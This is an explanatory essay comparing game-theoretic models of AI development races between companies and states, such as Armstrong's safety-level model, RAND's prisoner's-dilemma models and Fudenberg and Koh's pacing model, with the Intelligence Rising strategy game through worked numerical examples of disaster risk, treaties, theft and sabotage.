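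Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a state's chance of winning. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is decisive enough. In the example they plot, this happens when the decisiveness parameter m is above about 6.

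So whether inspections make a race safer depends on decisiveness, which nobody has measured for AI. The paper suggests that decisiveness is high when states expect rapid progress, and gives the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results in open journals. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was putting speed first. This fits the model, but the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which could explain the hurry without any change in decisiveness.

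In another version, the loser's safety counts too, so the chance of avoiding disaster is a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. Both states then become less careful, because a state's caution still slows it just as much, but part of the benefit now comes when its rival wins. Each may choose only half as much safety as when the winner alone matters if neither state knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both states' safety levels count equally.

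### Developers who copy whoever did well

The actors in these two models work out their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers copy others who earn more. Its simulated population has 100 developers who race in pairs. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's previous move.

A race lasts W rounds. Each round brings a small benefit, b, and the winner gets a large prize, B. Unsafe developers work v times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a disaster and lose everything. They may also be caught in any round, in which case they lose that round's benefit.

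If the prize is much larger than the benefits along the way, the average payoffs per round are roughly:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/2W | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)vB/W | (1 − p)vB/2W |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p > 1 − 1/v, where p is the chance that an unsafe developer loses its gains to a disaster and v is its speed relative to a safe developer. But safety spreads by copying only if safe developers earn more than unsafe ones against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p > 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would gain if all developers were safe, yet unsafe development spreads. In a short race, Han and colleagues think regulators need to enforce safety only in this range. The range widens as more teams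 join.

In a long race, the benefits along the way matter more relative to the prize. With a prize of 10,000 and a benefit of 4 per round, the prize is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds but only 0.01 per round in a race of a million. Safe strategies then usually dominate, and the model implies that developers should be encouraged to take more risks if disasters are unlikely enough.

That recommendation depends on the model's weakest assumption, that welfare consists only of the developers' earnings. The paper also covers disasters that harm the other racers, but it leaves out harm to people outside the race. If the model is extended so that each disaster also harms outsiders by h times a safe developer's share of the prize, the first threshold becomes (1 − 1/v)/(1 + h). With v = 1.5 and h = 10, it drops from 33% to 3%. The original rule may suit a race to sell image software, but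 it would be reckless for a technology that could kill people outside the race.

Some evidence suggests that people do respond to their rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money at once, but they built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not only to participants' taste for risk. Because the risk was private, the experiment doesn't show how people behave when a rival's carelessness could ruin them too.

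### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In the models so far, technology doesn't become safer with time. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), two states can wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge has three levels, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up one level. The state then decides whether to deploy the technology, and which version. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A state at the third level can deploy without any risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's by e.

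In this model, a safety advance can increase the overall risk. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state starts a level ahead, and each state has a 25% chance per period of reaching the next level. A weaker version has a 5% chance of disaster. If the most powerful version has a 22% chance of disaster per attempt, the states can settle on waiting, and both deploy a weaker version if the follower catches up. Under the model's rules, the overall chance of disaster is then about 4%.

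If researchers reduce the danger of the most powerful version from 22% to 15%, both states deploy it immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises to 16%. Even if the researchers cut that version's danger to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the overall chance of disaster would be about 5%, slightly higher than before they started.

This is called risk compensation. People take more risks when each risk seems smaller. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who may deploy the most powerful version anyway, so making it safer helps. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a partial safety advance until the technology is much safer. An umpire who gives every safety technology a fixed bonus leaves out this effect, unless the players themselves take more risks.

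The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* also differs from D/e on who is dangerous. In Armstrong's model, a larger lead never makes the leader less safe, and the leader can always choose a safety level that makes overtaking pointless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. But a capable and very hostile follower may gamble by deploying the technology it already has while the leader is still waiting, and it might win. In that case, the race can become safer once the follower draws level.

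The weakest assumption is that knowledge arrives at a fixed rate and costs nothing, so waiting makes the technology safer even if nobody pays for safety research. A version without a perfectly safe level gave similar results, but the states couldn't change the speed of research in that version either.

A related model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) adds a treaty. In this model, a leader can sometimes persuade a follower to give up one dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries. The deal doesn't need a court to enforce it, because both sides do better by keeping it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, this works only if the gap between the two is within certain limits.

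### Two countries and a table of payoffs

RAND has published two much simpler models of the United States and China. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives each country two options, a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

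| A country's expected payoff | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

A country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, neither wants to accelerate first, but each will do so if it expects the other to. This is a coordination game, and inspections can solve it by showing each side that the other is holding back.

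It isn't easy to tell which of the two games real companies are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer that everyone pause. The two games differ in whether a company would still hold back once its rivals had stopped and it could win by continuing.

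The weakest assumption, in the right-hand column, is that a second reckless project adds no danger. Once the rival accelerates, both countries lose c whether or not the other country accelerates too. An umpire who makes one shared safety roll for all labs assumes much the same. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that others could change, and changing it can eliminate the race. Suppose the first country to accelerate lowers everyone's payoff by 30, and the second lowers it by another 20. A country gains only 16 by accelerating, so it should now hold back whatever its rival does.

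They also let the countries choose over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. If each country sticks to one pace, mutual restraint lasts only if

q/(1 − q) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where q is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, C is what a country earns per round in the meantime if both hold back, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With a cost of 10, the expression in square brackets is 6. If q is 10%, restraint has to earn a country at least 0.67 more per round than racing, and if q is 50%, at least 6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. It may be impossible from the start if racing earns more in the meantime, as it well might for companies that sell their latest models.

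Other critics agree that the argument for racing can be described as a prisoner's dilemma but dispute the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers think and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. A game with a single simultaneous choice can't represent the second point, because neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, has sliders for readers' own estimates, including the probability of doom.

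In the other RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the countries can attack each other's projects. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but sabotage is each side's best policy whatever the other does. He then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from AGI, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

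The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition is the standard way out of a prisoner's dilemma. Each side cooperates now for fear that the other will punish it later. Abraham and colleagues also find that repetition can support restraint. But fear of punishment does little to restrain a country that expects a wonder weapon to leave its rival unable to retaliate.

Root's most doubtful starting assumption is that sabotage is the best policy whatever the rival does. It might not be if a failed cyberattack could start a war, or if the attacker needed the victim's help against a shared danger. Other writers think the threat of sabotage could support cooperation, because neither side would expect to race ahead without being sabotaged.

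### Companies that watch each other

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit alone would lead two companies to slow down.

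Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances at a fixed speed g, somewhere between the two. While the more advanced company is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the risk is a constant rate λ, pacing together is worth more than racing together when

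λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the companies get from racing. Suppose their profits grow 10% a year when both go at full speed, and developing safely is 60% as fast. Racing then adds 4 percentage points of growth a year, so pacing is better if the risk of disaster is above 4% a year.

Even then, the companies may not pace themselves. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low, and pacing is the only one when risk is high. At risk levels in between, both are stable, and what each company does depends on what it expects from the other. Faster safety research helps pacing, but racing remains an equilibrium even if safety moves almost as fast as AI can. Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

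In Armstrong's model, by contrast, information usually makes a race more dangerous. The models differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, while the two companies keep choosing. What Armstrong's teams know about a rival can therefore only affect how much risk they take, whereas each company can reward the other's restraint, but only if it can observe that restraint.

Monitoring is less clearly good in *Racing to Ruin*, which the same two economists wrote two months earlier. There a company can only continue or stop for good. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where further development adds more risk than profit in percentage terms, because each knows that the other will stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. But when companies also doubt each other's rationality,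 somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped and so prefers to stop second. Stopping first becomes safe again only when the news is fast enough.

The two models also differ on whether a pause removes the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, only development is dangerous, so the risk ends when the companies stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a system that is too advanced for current safety methods stays dangerous until safety work catches up. If a company pauses one year's progress ahead of safety, and safety work continues at 60% of full speed, the company stays at risk for another 20 months. An umpire who rules on a pause has to choose between the same two assumptions.

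The weakest assumption in the pacing model is that companies can't speed up safety research, since a profitable company could pay for more of it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead makes each firm's main choice how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the one that succeeds should expect to be worse off for it.

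Firms can also be too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy their AI and finds that a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments. A rush to deploy becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike, and a shared safety roll has the same effect in the games.

### What the models leave out

The table compares the models on the questions an umpire has to answer. "Fixed" means the modeller sets the value, and "choice" means the actors do.

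| Model | Speed of progress | Success of safety work | Number of winners | What rivals know | Treaties | Sabotage and war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Fixed capability; cutting safety adds to the score | Choice of safety level | Fixed at one | Fixed, in three versions | Omitted | Omitted |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same, plus luck | Choice; the loser's level can count too | Fixed at one | Fixed, in three versions | Omitted | Omitted |
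| Han and colleagues | Choice of two speeds | Fixed risk for unsafe work | One, or a shared prize | The rival's previous move | Omitted, though unsafe developers may be caught | Omitted |
| Stafford and colleagues | Fixed chance of learning more | Fixed risk for each version; choice of version | At most one | Each other's knowledge | Omitted here, added in *The IAEA Solution* | Omitted |
| RAND's two models | Choice of two speeds in Abraham's | Fixed cost if anyone accelerates in Abraham's | Fixed at one in Abraham's | Payoffs, but not the rival's current choice, in Abraham's | Restraint can last in some versions | Omitted by Abraham, a choice in Root's |
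| Fudenberg and Koh on pacing | Choice at every moment | Fixed speed | No finish line | Everything, or everything after a delay | Only restraint that serves both companies | Omitted |

The last column shows the largest difference from the games. A cyberattack and a nuclear strike decided the ending of the Singapore Agreement game, and most of these models include neither. Most also treat the speed of progress as given or as a simple choice, whereas growth models of takeoff derive it from the research that AI does.

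Published models also rest on assumptions that a reader who sees only their conclusions will miss. All the models in the table treat a country or company as a single actor, which leaves out elections and disagreements between laboratories and their governments. None includes an AI that acts on its own goals. Other assumptions come from the method rather than the equations. For example, when Stafford and colleagues find several equilibria, they report the safest, so their 4% figure applies to states that settle on that equilibrium.

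Readers of a published race model can find its assumptions and change them. Emery-Xu and colleagues disagreed with Armstrong's rule that the highest score always wins, so they replaced it, kept most of the other rules, and showed that more openness could then make a race safer. The players in the Singapore Agreement game had no similar way to test the ruling that exposed Alphabet's AGI project.

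## What happens when a game's rules and a race model are run on the same race?

The organiser of a game can test a ruling afterwards by giving a race model the same starting position and comparing the results. The organiser first matches the variables, for example by treating a system's chance of passing the safety check as the model's safety level. The scoring must match too, because a model can't predict what players will do unless it uses their goals. The organiser then runs the game's rules and the model, changing one assumption at a time until the results agree. The last change needed shows where the two differ.

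The example below is a new calculation, which neither the modellers nor the game designers have published.

### Two labs, one starting position

Lab A has a capability of 0.9 and lab B has 0.6. Enmity is 0.5, so each lab values a rival's safe victory halfway between its own victory and a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, which here is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Only the leader deploys, so the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.6, or 40%.

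In Intelligence Rising, both labs could deploy, each with its own safety roll, and one failure would be enough to cause a disaster. If each system has a 60% chance of being safe, both pass 36% of the time, so the chance of disaster rises from 40% with one system to 64% with two. If the umpire instead makes a single roll for both systems, the chance of disaster returns to 40%.

The gap may arise because the game and the model make different assumptions about whether labs fail independently, but letting only one lab deploy would also have closed it. An organiser should therefore try the changes in more than one order before attributing the gap to a particular rule.

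The example also assumes that B is as careful as A, but the model implies that B is less careful. A keeps its safety as low as 0.6 only because B is close behind. For B to be level with A, its capability minus its safety must equal A's, which is 0.3, so B's safety must be 0.3. B's low safety does no harm in the model, where A wins the tie and B never deploys, but in the game B's much less careful system gets its own safety check.

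| Who deploys, and how the umpire checks | Both labs at 0.6 | A at 0.6, B at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 40% disaster | 40% disaster |
| Both, with separate rolls | 64% | 82% |
| Both, with one shared draw | 40% | 70% |

The less careful lab determines the result of a shared draw, so with B at 0.3 the game no longer returns to 40%. The game and the race model agree only if B doesn't release its system. They therefore differ mainly on whether a lab that has lost the race still releases its system.

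In a real session, dice would decide how many labs finish. Suppose lab A rolls three dice, lab B rolls two, and a lab needs one success to finish. In the first round in which anyone finishes, A finishes alone 36% of the time, B finishes alone 19% of the time, and both finish 45% of the time. If each system has a 60% chance of being safe and the umpire rolls separately for each finished system, the chance of disaster is 51%. That is about halfway between the model's 40% and the 64% that would apply if both labs were certain to finish.

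The organiser also has to match what the labs know. The figures above assume that capabilities are public, but teams in the game can do research in secret. If each lab knows only its own capability, the formula for two labs is

safety = own capability / (1 + enmity)

A again chooses 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, while B chooses 0.4. In this example, secrecy doesn't change the danger from A, but it makes B somewhat safer if B deploys.

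### Reading the scoring as enmity

The player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, give no credit for surviving a rival's victory. A player who takes this literally would consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster, which means an enmity of 1. The leader's safety then falls to 0.3/1 = 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70% even if only one lab deploys. If both labs deploy with a safety of 0.3 and the umpire rolls separately for each, the chance is 91%. But B's own safety would be zero, so disaster would be certain if B deployed too.

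The slides and the model treat disaster the same way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong's model assumes a disaster affects every firm equally.

Enmity can change a lot during a session, as it did for one of the American players in the Singapore Agreement game. The player agreed to ignore Alphabet's forbidden research, and only afterwards realised that another team winning was better than everyone losing, and regretted not having demanded much more in return for breaking the treaty. The player also noticed that anyone who cared enough about the world's survival would stop minding who won, which is an enmity of zero, but felt that acting on this would spoil a competitive game. In the end the player backed Alphabet's attempt at AGI because it seemed better than letting China win.

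That last decision gives a rough measure of the player's enmity. Suppose the player thought Alphabet's system had a 70% chance of being safe and that China's victory would be safe. The gamble makes sense only if a Chinese victory is worth less than 0.7 to the player, so the player's enmity was above 0.3. An organiser could measure enmity before play by asking, "If your rival were about to win safely, how safe would your own system have to be for you to deploy first?" A player who answers 60% has an enmity of 0.4.

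The answer also connects enmity to the last-turn decision about deployment. If a catastrophe is L times as far below a rival's win as a rival's win is below one's own, then

enmity = 1 / (1 + L)

An L of zero gives an enmity of 1, an L of 1 gives 0.5, and an L of 99 gives 0.01.

If the players' answers differ, the trailing player's answer matters most. The leader, A, can be careful as long as the trailing player, B, doesn't want to overtake, and that depends on how B feels about A winning. With a lead of 0.3, A can be fully safe if B's enmity is 0.3 or less, however much A dislikes B. Organisers who want to know why a race went badly should therefore ask the second-place team what it was afraid of.

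*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) implies that fear of disaster may not help, because players in its model race and deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. Deciding safety with one shared draw has the same effect when a rival is about to deploy. An organiser could test this model against Armstrong's by giving half the groups a much more frightening briefing about AI disasters. Those groups should take more care under Armstrong's rule, but race just as hard as the others under the 2025 model.

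### Attacks, theft, treaties and elections

Armstrong's model leaves out several things that often decide a game, and some of them could reverse its conclusions.

An attack on the leader is the clearest case. If A's lead grows from 0.3 to 0.5, the model's leader chooses full safety and the chance of disaster falls from 40% to zero. But the facilitators of Intelligence Rising have often seen strong safety efforts fail near the end because a state that was behind started a conflict. Suppose such an attack leads to a war that everyone loses, and that it becomes more likely the longer A spends on safety. If a is the chance of an attack on a fully careful leader and s is A's safety, then

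P(good ending) = s × (1 − a × s)

With a = 0.4, A still does best with full safety, but the chance of disaster is 40%. With a = 0.8, A does best by cutting its safety to 0.625 to finish sooner. This lowers the chance of an attack to 50%, but the chance of disaster is 69%. If states attack only a lab that is clearly ahead, the larger lead makes the race more dangerous, which is the opposite of the model's result. An organiser who expects attacks could start from the models by Root, which include them.

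Theft has a simpler effect, which is to shrink the lead. If B steals enough to close half the gap, A's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list stolen models and research secrets among the most common events in their games. Late in a game, they often found one bloc ahead in AI research and the other ahead in cyber power, so the side with more reason to steal was also better at it. The model would then badly underestimate the danger unless the organiser reduced the lead first.

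A treaty could make the race safer than the model predicts. Suppose both labs promise full safety. If B keeps the promise, A wins safely, which is worth 0.5 to B. If B secretly cuts its safety to just under 0.7, it overtakes A and can expect almost 0.7. Inspections alone don't remove this temptation, because a cheat who gets caught and drops out still enjoys A's safe victory. B has to face a penalty as well:

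penalty ≥ 0.2 × (1 − c) / c

Here c is the chance that inspectors catch B. If c is 30%, the penalty must be at least 0.47, nearly as much as the gap between a rival's win and a disaster. If c is 70%, a penalty of 0.09 is enough. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and defections were common. Before taking this as evidence against treaties, the organiser should check what the umpire would have done to a team that got caught.

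An election can change enmity halfway through a race. Suppose one candidate has an enmity of 0.3 towards the leading country and the other has an enmity of 1. The leader can be fully safe if the first candidate wins, but the chance of disaster is 70% if the second does. If each is equally likely to win and the leader can adjust after the election, the average chance of disaster is 35%. A modeller who used the average enmity of 0.65 would get 54%.

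### When players can see what is coming

In a race model's equilibrium, each lab correctly expects what the other will do, but players in a game often don't. Alphabet's player in the Singapore Agreement game was shocked by how quickly and aggressively China responded to the company's open work on AGI. In a model, Alphabet would have expected China's attack and might have hidden the work or never started it.

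Foresight can also change the effect of ties. In the two-lab example, letting both labs deploy raised the chance of disaster from 40% to 64%, but only because the labs kept the safety levels they had chosen for a race with one winner. If each lab knows in advance that both will deploy, cutting safety gains it nothing and only raises the chance of disaster, so both should choose full safety.

Ties don't have to be certain for this to work. Let q be the chance that both finish together whatever their safety levels, and suppose a shared victory is worth 0.75 to each. Otherwise the lab with the higher score wins alone. If A is fully safe, B compares two payoffs:

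stay fully safe: 0.5 + 0.25q

cut safety to 0.7 and overtake: 0.7 − 0.175q

B stays safe if q is at least 47%. When A has three dice and B has two, the chance of a tie is 45%, just below that threshold. When both labs have three dice, it is 54%, which is above it. One more researcher on B's team could therefore make a dangerous race safe, provided that both teams understand what a tie means.

Players of Intelligence Rising don't seem to behave like this. Companies close to the top level often ignored safety until the end or tried to persuade governments to pay for it, then hurriedly assigned researchers to the missing safety technologies. They may not have expected a tie, or they may have cared more about winning alone. The organiser could find out which by telling teams the chance of a tie before they assign their researchers.

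### Comparisons that researchers have published

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an AI strategy game with an umpire. The nearest examples come from cyber defence, from forecasting and from laboratory experiments on AI races.

Colbert, Kott and Knachel (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming*, analysed a tabletop game at the US Army Research Laboratory about a fictional factory that makes packaged meals. The attackers proposed five ways to take over its machines. The defenders listed 15 protective measures, which formed four defence plans costing $65,000 to $264,000. Doing nothing was a fifth option. The teams also estimated the costs and chances of success. Colbert and colleagues put these numbers into payoff tables and looked for a pair of choices in equilibrium.

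When they counted both costs and results, no such pair existed. Against the most expensive defence, the attackers did best with an infected USB device, such as a mouse. The factory would then have preferred the cheapest plan. Against that plan, the attackers did better by getting an employee to plant a device or malware, so the factory would have needed a stronger defence. That defence made an attack on the wireless network more attractive, and the factory would then have returned to the most expensive plan.

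When the researchers changed only the scoring, so that it counted just the chance of a successful break-in, an equilibrium appeared. It paired the most expensive defence with the USB attack, which had a 25% chance of success. The result also depends on the value of the target, which the payoff tables imply was $1 million. At $100,000, the same formulas would give an equilibrium in which the factory does nothing and the attackers go through an employee.

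This comparison shows how to turn a game into a model, but it can't show whether the game or the model was right, because the model's numbers came from the players and no real attack followed. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) checked forecasts against the real outcomes of six past conflicts, including a nurses' strike, a dispute between American football players and team owners, and an argument over an investment at British Steel. Some participants acted out the conflict, others judged what would happen, and game theorists made forecasts using their own methods.

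| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 158 | 64% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |

*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) is a follow-up study of eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. It found that 62% of role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 31% for game theorists and 32% for students using unaided judgement. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a commentary on the first study, argues that the study's design favoured game theory, so the real advantage of role-play may be larger.

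Green also describes a New Zealand electricity company whose executives played the managers of competing generators. The behaviour in the role-play was so far from what the executives expected that they ignored it. A manager later said the role-play had correctly predicted the market, and that game theory had been no help.

Avin and colleagues cite related research by Green and others as a reason to use role-play to explore the future of AI. That research is a good reason to trust players over equations on whether a government will accept a treaty. Its support for trusting a whole AI game is much weaker, because Green's participants were predicting decisions that people had made and didn't need an umpire to decide whether a superintelligence was safe. An organiser could combine the methods by letting players decide whether to deploy a system and using a model to explore the consequences.

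### The same race with people, equations and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closest to running a game and a model on the same AI race, though no umpire took part. The researchers had expected people to take fewer risks when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They then built a model in which higher-earning strategies spread. When players in the model strongly favour successful strategies, the most common strategy at 10% risk is to be unsafe throughout, at 60% to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% to start safe and then copy the rival.

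To fit what people did, the researchers had to reduce the strength of this selection from 2 to 0.01 and add more random changes of strategy. They also chose the strategies after seeing which factors predicted people's choices. The model's agreement with the experiment is therefore weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be.

The payoffs suggest another reason why 60% and 90% looked alike. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, set out the rules in full. The prize is 100, and a race lasts nine rounds on average. For players who never change their choice, the expected payoffs are:

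| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a 10% risk, a player does best by being unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the best choice is to match the rival, so what players expect from each other may matter more than the exact risk. This fits the finding that participants were more likely to be unsafe after their opponent had been.

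The experiment also gives some support to Armstrong's rule that a larger lead makes the leader safer. After a round in which both players chose the safe option, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe one. But the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same race, after testing their understanding of it with 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Models could recall the rules well and still make mistakes about the state of the race or the payoff of a choice. Giving them correct arithmetic, or changing how they had to label their answers, could change their later moves even though the rules were the same. Two models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices could also respond very differently to a rival.

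Organisers should check human players in the same way before comparing their choices with a model's. In the Singapore Agreement game, Alphabet's player thought one research project would be enough to produce AGI, but another step was needed. An analyst who treated the decision to start that project as a deliberate gamble would overestimate the player's willingness to take risks.

### What can't be matched

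Intelligence Rising is hard to compare with a model mainly because nobody has published the game's safety threshold. An outsider might reasonably put a finished system's chance of being safe anywhere from 50% to 80%. With two separate rolls, the chance of disaster would then be between 36% and 75%. That range includes the model's 40%, so the outsider couldn't tell whether the game is more pessimistic than the model.

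The results could also match by accident. If each system in the game has a 77% chance of being safe, two separate rolls give about a 40% chance of disaster, the same as a single leader with a 60% chance of being safe. An organiser who looked only at the final figure would miss that the game's labs are more careful and its rules harsher. Changing the number of labs would reveal the difference, since a third lab at 77% raises the game's chance of disaster to 54%.

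Some of the game's variables, such as global stability and soft power, have no counterpart in Armstrong's model, and a model with a single decision can't represent a team losing trust over six rounds. The organiser can hold such variables fixed and compare only the last turn, when few choices remain. This works for deployment and safety, but not for a treaty whose success depends on all the earlier turns.

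### Agreement among people who read the same papers

Suppose a game and a model each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and both answer yes, the odds of yes rise by a factor of 16. If the umpire took the answer from the model, the odds rise only by a factor of 4, because the game adds no further evidence.

The people who made Intelligence Rising had ties to those who made the race models. Armstrong and his co-authors published their model at the Future of Humanity Institute, where the game later got its first structured version. They thanked Anders Sandberg, who later helped design the game, for helpful discussions. The game's facilitators also kept up with research on AI strategy. Influence has gone the other way too, since the paper on the falling-behind experiment cites Gruetzemacher and colleagues among works that describe AI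 development as a race.

None of this shows that anyone copied a rule, and the game and the model give clearly different results for how many labs deploy. Their differences are often more informative than their agreements, because shared sources can't explain them.

The most important assumption that the game and the model share may be that safety work slows a lab down. In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety reduces a lab's speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, perhaps because safer systems are also more reliable and easier to build on, B would have to cut its safety twice as far to overtake A. A could then choose full safety, and the chance of disaster in the two-lab example would fall from 40% to zero. Running the game and the model with their usual rules would never reveal this, because both make labs give up a lot of speed for safety.
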